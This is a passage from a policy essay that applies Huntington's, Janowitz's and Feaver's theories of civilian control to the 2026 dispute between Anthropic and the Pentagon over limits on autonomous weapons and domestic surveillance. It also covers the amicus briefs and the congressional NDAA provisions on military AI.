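Brooks argues that Huntington's norms undermine their own aims. Officers who are trained to avoid politics can be badly prepared to recognize when they are acting politically. The norms require deference to civilians but also reserve a sphere of operational decisions for officers, which civilians then struggle to oversee. They also encourage officers to develop tactical skill and neglect strategy, because strategy cannot be separated from politics.

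Brooks opens with the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal and other commanders pressed President Obama for a large counterinsurgency campaign and, according to the accounts she cites, were closed to options that might have served Obama's aims better. A decade later, McChrystal explained that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that as a "technician" he had needed the troops. Brooks sees this as a case of Huntington's division of labour producing poor advice.

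Huntington's defenders can answer that he never made military autonomy absolute. On their reading, a general who leaves a president without real options violates the theory, so the case shows officers misreading it. Brooks could fairly respond that a theory has a practical problem if generations of officers misread it in the same way. Richard Hooker, in *Soldiers of the State*, rejected the wider charge that civilian control was eroding as "largely inaccurate and badly overwrought." But he was answering critics who wrote well before Brooks, and her complaint about the norms themselves does not depend on that charge.

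Classics of Strategy offers a different defence, borrowed from Peter Feaver, a critic of Huntington. It argues that Huntington's theory has outlived its rivals because, unlike them, it starts from democratic theory, and because civilian and military roles do seem to be distinct. These reasons explain the theory's popularity better than they show it to be true. The United States prevailed in the Cold War without giving up liberalism, although Huntington had thought it would have to, and civilians intruded on military matters throughout. Lincoln and Churchill won their wars while interfering in operations and even tactics. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak, 2022) tested the theory on the Canadian military and reported a "triumph of subjective control."

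### Whom Huntington supports

Huntington's theory supports the Pentagon's position against Anthropic. In his account, officers serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state," and an AI company has no such authority. Anthropic's limits also somewhat resemble what he called subjective control, since they give one civilian group more power over the military and move it towards that group's values. He would probably have seen the company's scruples as the liberal distrust of military power that he warned about. But the resemblance to subjective control is partial, because the groups he described wanted to dominate the armed forces, while Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses of one product and had no say over promotions, budgets or strategy.

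His remark about slogans applies to the Pentagon as well, since no general had defied anyone. Hegseth and Michael also spoke as if elected leaders were a single body. Huntington argued in his 1956 article *Civilian Control and the Constitution* that the Constitution obstructs civilian control in the twentieth century. It divides authority over the military between the President and Congress, so officers answer to civilians who may disagree with each other.

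Huntington would also have had reason to object to Hegseth's interference in the professional sphere, even if he had no sympathy for Anthropic. Choosing suppliers and deciding whether to surveil Americans are matters of policy, but judging whether a model is reliable enough to select targets is much closer to the expertise that Huntington reserved for officers. In his January memorandum to the Department of War, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers." He told Michael's office to set up a board with authority to waive any requirement not in statute.

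Serving officers have said little in public, as Huntington's norms require. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They cannot speak for the officer corps, and Huntington would hardly have welcomed even retired generals joining a political fight. Under his theory, the state has a better claim than the supplier to decide lawful uses, and officers have a claim to judge reliability that neither Hegseth nor Amodei recognized.

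Brooks's doubts about oversight also apply to the Pentagon's argument. Hegseth wants to give AI models to three million military and civilian personnel. Under an "any lawful use" clause, those personnel will make most of the decisions about what to ask, not elected leaders. Brooks wrote in 2020 that Trump had given commanders remarkable operational autonomy and had allowed less transparency about the country's wars. If that pattern continues, removing a supplier's limit will mostly hand the choice to an analyst or a colonel, whom the Secretary can at least order to stop.

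## The case that a supplier's refusal can protect civilian control

The Secretary can order an analyst or a colonel to stop, but only the President can order the Secretary to stop, and only voters or Congress can remove a President. Defenders of Anthropic's limits worry most about the officials at the top of this chain. They agree with the Pentagon that people whom the public can remove should make decisions about force, but they argue that some uses of AI would make those people harder to remove.

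People who make this argument usually combine it with two others. Amodei made all three in one interview on February 27, hours after Hegseth announced the designation. According to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that a private company can choose what to sell and that Anthropic is a good judge of what its models can do reliably. He also said that a country with an army of drones needs to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no." Each argument would justify a different limit, and none alone justifies both of Anthropic's limits.

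### The freedom to choose what to sell

Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon had other providers. He said he would have disagreed with a decision to drop Anthropic for one of them, but would have respected it. A group of former senior national security officials made the same argument to the appeals court in Washington in Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, just as the department may refuse to contract with it. The signatories included John Bellinger and Peter Keisler, who both held senior legal posts under George W. Bush.

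This argument justifies declining a contract or offering one on conditions that the buyer can read and reject. It does not justify hidden restrictions, which the buyer has no chance to reject, or restrictions added after troops have come to depend on the product. Anthropic's two limits were neither hidden nor added that late.

But a supplier's freedom to decide whether to sell has no particular connection with civilian control, since it protects refusals made for foolish reasons as well as good ones. That freedom entitled Anthropic to refuse, but it doesn't establish whether the refusal benefited the public.

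Twenty-two former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief. According to Newsday, they included Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general who once ran the CIA, and Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who led the response to Hurricane Katrina. They accused Hegseth of misusing his authority for "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership." They also warned that sudden uncertainty about a technology embedded in many military systems could disrupt planning and put soldiers at risk.

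*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the group's view that government actions without a legal foundation weaken a military grounded in the rule of law. In another brief in April, former service secretaries said that the designation damages public confidence that the law governs the military (MLex, *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military*, 2026).

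These arguments concern the punishment. The former secretaries, who had exercised civilian control themselves, argued that a civilian leader's authority comes from the law and is limited by it. Someone could agree with all of this and still think the Pentagon should never have signed a contract with such limits.

### What a maker knows about its product

Amodei told CBS News that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved, and that an autonomous weapon might shoot a civilian or fire on its own side. His interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, objected that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft fairly well because aircraft have been around for a long time, while the computation that goes into AI models doubles every four months. On this view, the maker knows things about the product that the customer has not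 yet had time to learn.

Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI backed Amodei in their own brief. They wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting," as Lima-Strong and Hendrix report. Their view deserves some weight because they build similar models and their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. But they signed as individuals, and engineers who sign such briefs are probably more worried than their colleagues.

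Amodei gave no error rates to support this expert opinion, either in the interview or in his February statement. He also did not say how reliable a model would have to be before Anthropic lifted the limit. Without such a standard, the Pentagon cannot know what it would have to prove, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reason for the limit still holds.

The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of scholars who also filed a brief, pointed to a firmer standard at Waymo, the self-driving car company, which expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Testers could set a similar standard for weapons by putting a model and trained soldiers through the same scenarios and counting how often each chose the wrong target. Some scenarios would include civilians, others damaged sensors or an enemy trying to deceive the model and soldiers.

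A model that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average might still make far more on its worst day. Suppose soldiers pick a wrong target once in 100 decisions and the model once in 1,000. Soldiers differ from one another, so their mistakes are scattered. A thousand drones running the same model could go for months without a mistake and then make hundreds in an hour because they have all met a kind of vehicle that the model misidentifies. On the other hand, a model that generally does worse than soldiers might be the better choice against an incoming missile, when no soldier could react in time.

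If current models are this unreliable, the maker has good reason to warn the customer, to refuse to certify the product for targeting, or to bar that use until tests show that the model works. The maker's case is somewhat stronger here than it is for an aircraft's speed limit. A pilot who exceeds the limit mostly risks his own life and his crew's, but a commander who relies on an unreliable targeting model also endangers civilians who never accepted the risk.

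A limit imposed because a system is unreliable should also end once the system becomes reliable. Amodei accepted this and offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable. He told CBS News that Anthropic had proposed building prototypes "in a sandbox," meaning a closed test environment, but that the department was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's concern about weapons was technical and not a cover for disapproval.

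Emil Michael said the military was developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek. He traced the dispute over autonomous weapons to a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, which would put American weapons in space. He came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle. In principle, varying autonomy with risk is better than a flat ban, because shooting down a missile in space and targeting one man in a crowd carry very different risks. But this approach depends on honest testing, and Hegseth's January memorandum had listed testing among the areas to clear of "blockers."

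Reliability is not a reason for the limit on surveillance, although Anthropic has tried to present it as one. In its appeal, Anthropic told the court that Claude was not safe for mass domestic surveillance because the law does not yet reflect how much a model can work out from huge stores of data on Americans. This is a complaint about the law, and it would be stronger if the model made no mistakes, because the model would then be a more effective surveillance tool.

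### The theologians' stricter view

The fourteen theologians and ethicists agreed with Amodei that today's models are too unreliable for targeting, but they would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons were perfectly reliable. They rely on the just-war tradition, which holds that force must be proportionate to a legitimate military goal and must spare noncombatants. In their view, a human must judge whether each act of violence meets both requirements. They call such judgements "prudential—not mere pattern matching," so no improvement in the machine would remove the need for a human. They add that autonomous weapons obscure who is responsible for a death and speed up decisions until people may have no part in them.

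A commander could reply that he makes the judgement in advance. If he switches on an automatic gun to defend a ship in an empty sea, he has already considered what it might hit. This seems right for the ship but much less convincing for a weapon that searches a town for hours, because the commander cannot weigh the danger to people who have not yet walked into view.

If the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists are right, every supplier should refuse and no government should use fully autonomous weapons. They note in their brief that the Holy See has called for a global moratorium. They acknowledge that their position is "more strident" than Anthropic's, but that phrase understates the difference. Amodei thinks democracies may eventually need such weapons, so the theologians are supporting a limit that Anthropic may one day drop.

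### Uses that weaken the voters' hold on leaders

Before the break with the Pentagon, Amodei made a broader political argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He named four technologies that an autocracy could use to oppress its citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that gives strategic advice. Only the first two matched limits in the Pentagon contract.

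Surveillance affects elections by hindering the political work that comes before them. Voters can remove a government only if opponents can organize, donors can give money and officials can tell journalists about abuses. A government that can map who meets whom can identify these people early. Even if it arrests no one, people who think the government is watching them tend to be careful about whom they meet. The election still takes place and the winner still has a mandate, but the opposition is weaker than it would have been.

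The theologians make a related argument from the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the smallest competent body should handle a decision. Mass surveillance moves the power to watch and judge people from towns and states to a remote central authority, and they think it can lead towards totalitarianism. Subsidiarity fits Anthropic's case poorly, though, because a company that sells to the whole federal government is also remote from those towns.

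The danger with weapons is that too few people have to agree to their use. Amodei asked CBS News viewers to imagine 10 million drones under the command of one person or a small group. A president who wants to use an ordinary army against his opponents needs thousands of people to understand the order and carry it out. Any of them can question it, delay it or testify about it afterwards. If the drones need only a few operators, far fewer people can do so.

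This is the strongest argument for a supplier's refusal because it starts from the Pentagon's own premise. The Pentagon asks suppliers to defer to officials because voters can remove those officials. If a lawful use of AI makes officials harder for voters to remove, it also weakens the reason to defer to them. The argument could therefore justify a limit on a use that is legal and works perfectly, which the argument from reliability cannot do.

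This argument does not cover everything Anthropic wanted to forbid. A drone swarm defending Taiwan or a laser protecting a base would hardly affect American voters' ability to remove their leaders. On this argument alone, a supplier could object to mass surveillance and autonomous force at home, and perhaps to any system that lets a handful of people command a very large force. To forbid autonomous weapons everywhere, Anthropic also needs the argument from reliability.

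The protection was weak in practice as well. Anthropic could not see or stop a forbidden use on the classified networks, so an official planning an abuse could have ignored the contract or used another company's model. The refusal probably did more good by making the negotiation public. Outsiders began to read these contracts' terms closely, and OpenAI tightened its own wording on purchased data within the week.

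Amodei's arguments are also in tension with each other. A supplier's freedom to choose what it sells is easiest to defend when the Pentagon has plenty of other suppliers. But if one of them permits the forbidden use, the limit protects nobody from that use. A supplier's limit can restrain a government only if good models are scarce or all their makers refuse, and in either case a few companies hold real power over public policy. In February 2026, Claude was the only model on the classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal could have had some effect, but this was also when the Pentagon had the most reason to resent it.

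### Janowitz and the constabulary force

Amodei's argument about drones assumes that the values of the people who carry out orders help keep a military under control. The sociologist Morris Janowitz developed a similar theory in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), a study of the careers and beliefs of American officers. According to *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz’s The Professional Soldier*, his book and Huntington's have been the touchstones of the field for almost six decades.

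Janowitz thought that nuclear weapons had changed the purpose of armed forces, because a war fought for total victory could now destroy both sides. He proposed that the military become what he called a constabulary force. According to the definition that the Australian Army Research Centre quotes, such a force is always ready to act, is "committed to the minimum use of force," and seeks workable relations between states instead of victory. The word "constabulary" suggests police officers, who normally use force to restore order, not to destroy an enemy.

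Janowitz found two schools of thought among officers. Absolutists saw warfare as the basis of international relations and total victory as its goal. Pragmatists saw warfare as one of three tools, alongside economic and ideological ones, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Professional Soldier*. Janowitz preferred the pragmatists, and Soeters and Shields (2013), in *Extending the Legacy of Morris Janowitz*, trace this preference to the philosopher John Dewey. Travis (2020), in *Decoding Morris Janowitz*, argues that the same division still explains debates inside the American security establishment.

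The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* contrasts Huntington, who wanted some cultural distance between officers and civilian society, with Janowitz, who wanted integration. Janowitz expected officers to obey civilians because law and tradition required it, and because professional standards and ties to civilian life led them to share society's values. Officers would need a political education to understand what force could and could not achieve. He also wanted civilians outside the services to supervise budgets and missions closely, because he did not think good values were enough. Scholars call this combination pragmatic professionalism.

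One difficulty is that officers who learn to think politically may start to act politically. According to a comparison of the two theories on the reference site Contemporary Thinkers, Janowitz's version is preferable for the years after Vietnam, but too much political sensitivity and integration would undermine officers' professional detachment. The theory is also vague. Janowitz himself wrote in a later article that the book had "vaguely expressed" the idea of a constabulary. A disobeyed order is easy to notice, but the theory offers no similarly clear way to tell when officers have stopped sharing society's values. It also offers no way to choose between values when society is divided.

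Australia's experience suggests that a force can take on the constabulary work the theory describes without developing the closer ties to the public that are also part of the theory. The Australian Army Research Centre sees some features of the constabulary force in the country's military, but says that its professional soldiers have arguably grown further from society since the Vietnam War.

### Can a supplier carry society's values into the military?

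Janowitz's theory gives Anthropic some support. Using minimum force requires someone to judge how much is enough, and the limit on autonomous weapons keeps a person in a position to do that. Janowitz also expected values to reach the military through the people it recruited and taught. As software takes over work that those people did, the way developers build that software will influence how the military behaves.

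The values behind the two limits seem to be widely shared. Microsoft told the California court that American AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control. It called this position "broadly supported by American society, as the government acknowledges," according to Newsday. The Pentagon answered that existing law and its own policies made written limits unnecessary. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael told CBS News.

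Janowitz would have agreed in part, since he relied on officers' professional standards. But he also wanted outside oversight, and the department can rewrite its own policies. According to Amodei, the Pentagon once offered contract language that appeared to accept both limits but added phrases like "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate," which would have left the department to supervise itself.

Still, a company is a poor substitute for the institutions Janowitz had in mind. Military academies and congressional committees are public bodies, and citizens can argue about what they teach and decide. Anthropic's values come from its founders, staff and investors, and nobody is required to check them against the country's. An educated officer can also apply a value to an unexpected case and explain the decision afterwards to a superior or a court-martial, which a contract term cannot do.

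Janowitz's theory therefore supports building society's values into military AI, but gives little support to letting the supplier choose those values. Under this theory, a supplier would act more like a teacher, telling officers and legislators what the model cannot safely do and then letting them decide.

### Unelected suppliers and changing values

Kent asked Amodei why Americans should trust the head of a private company, rather than the federal government, to make these decisions. Amodei agreed that the arrangement was "not tenable" in the long term and said that Congress should act, but that Congress moves slowly and somebody had to draw a line in the meantime. Kent said that if AI keeps developing at this pace, the government will never catch up. Amodei replied that it has to catch up only once, because the issues are few.

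This reply is unconvincing. Amodei's essay named two other dangerous uses, and new models will probably bring more. A limit meant to last until Congress acts could last many years, and a company would meanwhile be making a choice that he says belongs to legislators.

The company's values could also change. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, which commits it legally to a public purpose as well as to profit, but voters cannot enforce that purpose. In an April court filing, Anthropic named Google and Amazon as the only publicly held companies that own 10% or more of its stock. Both have since agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks for lawful uses. These agreements show that large shareholders can have other interests, though not that either company has pressed Anthropic to give up its limits. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in negotiations by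 the time of the break. It kept the last two even though it lost a great deal by doing so, which is good evidence of its present leaders' convictions but weak evidence of what their successors will believe.

Some human rights groups object that Anthropic's limits permit too much. The Abolitionist Law Center (2026), Access Now and two other organizations filed a brief supporting neither side. They argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was already illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether targets were lawful. They also accused both Anthropic and the Pentagon of war crimes in Iran. Michael De Dora of Access Now said that neither of them "gets to define for themselves" what counts as safe or lawful targeting.

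The groups identify a real risk, whether or not their accusation is fair. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of what the department wanted to do. A well-publicized refusal of the rest could reassure people about everything the company accepted, including strikes in which a person approves each target but has only seconds to look at it.

Defenders of Anthropic also have to consider what other suppliers might forbid. Suppose that a future president and Congress decide to arm an ally under attack, and that the owners of a leading AI company oppose the policy. They sell the Pentagon a model on condition that nobody use it to plan the deliveries. The freedom to sell protects this company as much as it protects Anthropic. The other two arguments don't protect it, because the model can plan deliveries reliably and arming an ally doesn't make it harder for voters to remove their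 leaders. Someone who defends Anthropic on those two grounds can therefore consistently criticize the second company.

Other cases are harder to classify. A supplier might forbid the Pentagon from using its model to search soldiers' social media accounts for links to violent groups. The supplier could call this mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon could call it ordinary security vetting. Both would have reasonable arguments, but as parties to the disputed contract, neither could settle the matter for the public.

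## The case that Congress should set the limits

If Anthropic and the Pentagon cannot settle such questions for the public, Congress is the obvious body to do it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued for this in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, published a week before Hegseth's deadline. He found merit in both positions and thought that in principle Anthropic could keep its limits and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. But he objected to a Secretary and a chief executive negotiating rules that legislators ought to make.

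Daniel Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding, reached the same conclusion in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. He thinks the Pentagon should keep final authority over lawful uses, but that Congress should first openly debate where to set the legal limits. He reasons that people will treat a safeguard as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it, and that putting it in a statute can make it a stable expectation.

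### Regulation by contract

Jessica Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual suppliers, and each agreement binds only its signers.

The public has seen very little of these agreements. OpenAI published selected clauses of its deal but did not say what kind of contract it was, which affects whether anyone can enforce the clauses. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard terms and a procedure for disputes. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction," which falls outside that regulation, so the parties have only the protections they negotiate. If a model reaches the military through a contractor such as Palantir,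 a separate private contract with different terms may apply.

Suppliers also negotiate in a hurry and under pressure. OpenAI settled its deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted it was "rushed." The company tightened the surveillance clause after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. The public could object to that clause only because OpenAI had chosen to publish it.

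Because the terms differ, the analyst who wanted to profile every resident of a city would face one rule on Claude and another on Google's model, although the residents and their rights would be the same. If the agency broke the contract, the supplier's remedy would come too late to help the residents. Tillipman explains that under the ordinary rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and recovers money, if anything, months or years later. A contract's limits also end with the contract. Anthropic's two limits stopped applying when the Pentagon removed Claude, whereas a statute would have applied to whichever model came next.

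The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy has the same weakness, because Hegseth imposed it by memorandum and the next Secretary can withdraw it the same way. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. A published standard clause solves the problems of secrecy and of terms that vary by supplier, but the executive branch can still withdraw it whenever it wants.

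### Civilian control under a divided Constitution

Hegseth's decision was only part of civilian control, because Congress shares that control with the President. Congress funds the armed forces, declares war, and makes rules for their "Government and Regulation." It can prohibit troops from using their weapons in certain ways, and the Secretary must follow those limits, although Congress cannot order troop movements itself.

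The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Little v. Barreme* in 1804. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The Secretary of the Navy told his captains to seize ships coming from those ports as well, and Captain George Little captured a ship under that order. The Court held Little liable for damages because the Secretary, though a civilian authority, could not legalize a seizure that the statute had not authorized.

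The present case is harder because Congress has mostly been silent about what the military may do with AI models. In 1952, when the Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Hegseth had wide authority to seek better contract terms, but he could not say that Congress had considered autonomous targeting by language models and approved it. When Michael described democracy as Congress writing the bills and people complying, he therefore assumed a decision that Congress had not made.

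Congress's authority over the military has limits too. A statute that required a committee to approve each strike, rather than banning a category of weapon, would very probably intrude on the President's authority as commander in chief.

In his 1956 article, Huntington considered this divided authority a defect. A general who dislikes the Secretary's policy on autonomous weapons can take the complaint to a sympathetic committee and play one set of civilians against the other. That is a drawback, but the Constitution imposes it, and a Secretary cannot avoid it by treating his own preference as civilian control.

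### A different president and a different supplier

Rozenshtein said he did not trust the Trump administration to stay within even the loose limits of current law, which made it easy to side with Anthropic. To set that distrust aside, he imagined an ordinary administration of either party in 2029. It inherits models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok model the current administration has put on classified networks. xAI refuses to let the government use the models for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Rozenshtein thinks that president should be free to stop doing business with xAI.

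This version of the test is rather easy, since Anthropic also accepts that the government may stop buying from it. The test is more useful if the 2029 president wants to forbid every military contractor to do business with xAI, as Hegseth announced for Anthropic. Someone who would call that an abuse has to say the same about Anthropic's treatment. Conversely, someone who resents xAI's conditions but admires Anthropic's needs a reason other than politics, such as unreliable targeting or the danger to voters' control over their leaders.

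Supporters of the Pentagon can test the "any lawful use" clause by imagining it under a president they fear, whose officials buy location records and ask a model to list everyone who regularly visits a gun shop or a particular church. If they would want a rule against that, they should want it now, because the next administration will inherit the models and the data.

Congress does not pass the test perfectly either, since a different majority could authorize the surveillance. Some lawmakers, as incumbents, might also gain from a tool that weakens their opponents. But legislation faces checks that are almost entirely missing from a negotiation between two executives. A bill must pass both chambers and usually needs the President's signature, opponents can read it and campaign against it, courts can review the resulting law, and a later Congress can repeal it.

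### What Congress did in 2026

Members of Congress responded to the ultimatum mostly with letters. On February 27 Senators Ed Markey and Chris Van Hollen, both Democrats, led one that called the threats "an extraordinary and deeply alarming abuse of government power," according to the Office of Sen. Markey. In a letter to Hegseth the same day, the Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) wrote that the ultimatum risked sidestepping Congress's oversight. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, was calmer. He expected an agreement and said there were "other sources" if Anthropic declined, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). The letters were not binding, and Hegseth announced the designation on the afternoon of February 27.

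Congress usually sets binding rules for the military through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how recent versions approached autonomous weapons one step at a time. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its directive on those weapons, and the fiscal 2025 act required annual reports through 2029. The fiscal 2026 act also required the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days whenever it waives the directive, but none of these provisions forbids a weapon.

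The 2026 act was firmer about suppliers. It bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service and reserves decisions about targeting and launch for federal employees and the armed forces. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, reads this as a rebuff to SpaceX and other companies that hoped to own parts of Golden Dome and license them to the government, an arrangement that raised fears that a contractor could switch off the country's defences. Congress had therefore legislated against one kind of private veto before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. It banned a specific arrangement for a specific function and did not require suppliers to accept every lawful use of what they sell.

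For fiscal 2027 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further. It approved its bill on June 10, by 18 votes to 9 according to Breaking Defense (2026). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Republican majority accepted text based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Under the committee's text:

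- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.
- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- No AI may make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text also bans using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That sounds broader than Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, though Liang finds the surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. On weapons, the committee was clearly more permissive than Anthropic. It largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and kept the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human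 judgment," which does not require a person to approve each target.

The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. It gave the department a year to update its policy, far longer than Trump's June memorandum allowed, and listed subjects for the policy to cover, including procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force.

The Senate bill stalled after June. On July 14, a motion to move towards debating it got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

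On December 8 Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House committee, had a new text ready, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. One section covers standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, which is close to the case Michael used against Anthropic's flat ban. The text had no bill number yet, so the Senate committee's framework was still a proposal on that date.

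### Slow laws and secret uses

This record supports the complaint that Congress is too slow. The fiscal 2026 act ordered a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models but gave the department until June 2027 to design it and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Suppliers will have replaced most of today's models by then. Congress also struggles with more basic duties. Fiscal 2025 was the first year the military spent entirely on stopgap funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

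Even a slow legislature can write useful rules if they govern how AI is used rather than the models themselves. A ban on profiling a whole city would not become outdated when a supplier releases a new model, whereas a required test score might. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress make detailed rules expire after a year or two, so that it has to revisit them, and let the Pentagon waive some requirements when it has good reason. Waivers would need close oversight, because a broad enough waiver would leave the limits to department policy again.

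Secrecy is a more serious problem. A person an agency has profiled on a classified network will probably never find out, and so cannot sue. Congress depends on what the Pentagon tells it. At the end of June, the public could not tell whether the Pentagon had set up the steering committee on advanced AI that Congress had ordered it to create by April 1. The Senate text would assign testing of autonomous weapons to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

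Even so, Congress is better placed than Anthropic, which could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, demand records and withhold money. The new waiver notices must be unclassified, with a classified annex where necessary, and Lawfare notes that they also let Congress see the department's legal analysis. The Senate has proposed a record of each system's targeting logic, which investigators could examine after a mistake. These powers only work if members use them, and in July the Office of Sen. Warren (2026) was still pressing the Pentagon by letter about its AI contracts and purchases of Americans' data.

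Amodei's main justification for acting alone was that no law yet existed. Until there is one, Castro would allow suppliers' safeguards as a backstop alongside the Pentagon's own controls. Rozenshtein doubts that suppliers' safeguards achieve much, because the government can buy an unrestricted model elsewhere. Both views are compatible with a supplier offering a limit openly and treating it as provisional.

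The supplier would then have to judge when Congress had settled the question. A requirement to report on autonomous weapons does not approve them, so Anthropic could reasonably say that the question was still open in February 2026. If the Senate committee's text became law, its ban on surveillance would probably cover much of what Anthropic wanted to forbid. But Congress would also have permitted autonomous weapons under stated conditions. Anthropic could still decline to supply a model it considered too unreliable for them, but it could no longer say that it was keeping a limit in place until Congress acted.

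## Whether a supplier's refusal counts as disobedience

Much of the argument depends on what role a supplier has. Wildeford noted that Raytheon does not choose targets for its missiles. Comparing an AI company to Raytheon treats it as a servant of the state. Anthropic describes itself as a seller that may turn a customer down. Thayer and his colleagues at AFPI fear that a company could act as a rival decision-maker, shaping how the country fights by withholding or altering something the military needs.

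People can disobey only someone they have a duty to obey. A chauffeur who drives to the wrong address has disobeyed his employer, but a car dealer who refuses to sell to a customer hasn't disobeyed anyone. The political scientist Peter Feaver developed a theory of what counts as disobedience and what prevents it, but he had generals in mind, and the theory only partly fits companies.

### Feaver's armed servants

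*The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) describes the difficulty of keeping a military both strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. Huntington and Janowitz both relied on professionalism to reconcile the two. Huntington expected officers to obey in return for autonomy, while Janowitz expected them to obey because they shared society's values. Feaver thought that neither explained how civilians control the military from day to day.

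*Agency Theory*, a review essay on Feaver's book *Armed Servants* (2003), adds that Huntington's account is nearly circular. He defined a professional officer corps partly by its readiness to obey, then used professionalism to explain why officers obey. The essay concedes that the explanation may avoid this circularity if officers obey because they get something in return. Feaver built his theory on such incentives.

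Feaver took the framework from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have different aims and usually knows more about the work. A mechanic, for example, can recommend repairs that the car's owner can't judge. In Feaver's version, civilian leaders are the principals and officers are the agents. An officer is "working" when he diligently does what civilians want and "shirking" when he pursues some other goal, however much effort he puts into it. A general who inflates the cost of a mission he dislikes is shirking, and Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, also counts foot-dragging and leaks to the press.

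Feaver thought that civilians want two things from the military. The functional goal is for the military to do what they asked, competently and with full effort. The relational goal is for civilians to make the key decisions, choose which decisions to leave to officers, and keep their authority over time. On this view, an army shirks if it fights a battle without permission, even if it wins.

Feaver wrote that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." In a 2021 article that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, he and the historian Richard Kohn explained that civilians' authority comes from the electorate, not from superior wisdom. Feaver thought officers may argue hard against a foolish adventure but must then carry it out, because "foolish working" serves the republic better than "enlightened shirking." He and Kohn also concluded that leaders with a right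 to be wrong have a right to hear the viable options, so an adviser who hides one undermines them.

Civilians can watch their agents by choosing officers carefully and rewarding good behaviour with autonomy. They can also rely on "fire alarms," such as journalists, think tanks and rival services, who have their own reasons to report misconduct. They can conduct "police patrols" through audits, inspections and hearings. The most intrusive step is to take back a task they have delegated.

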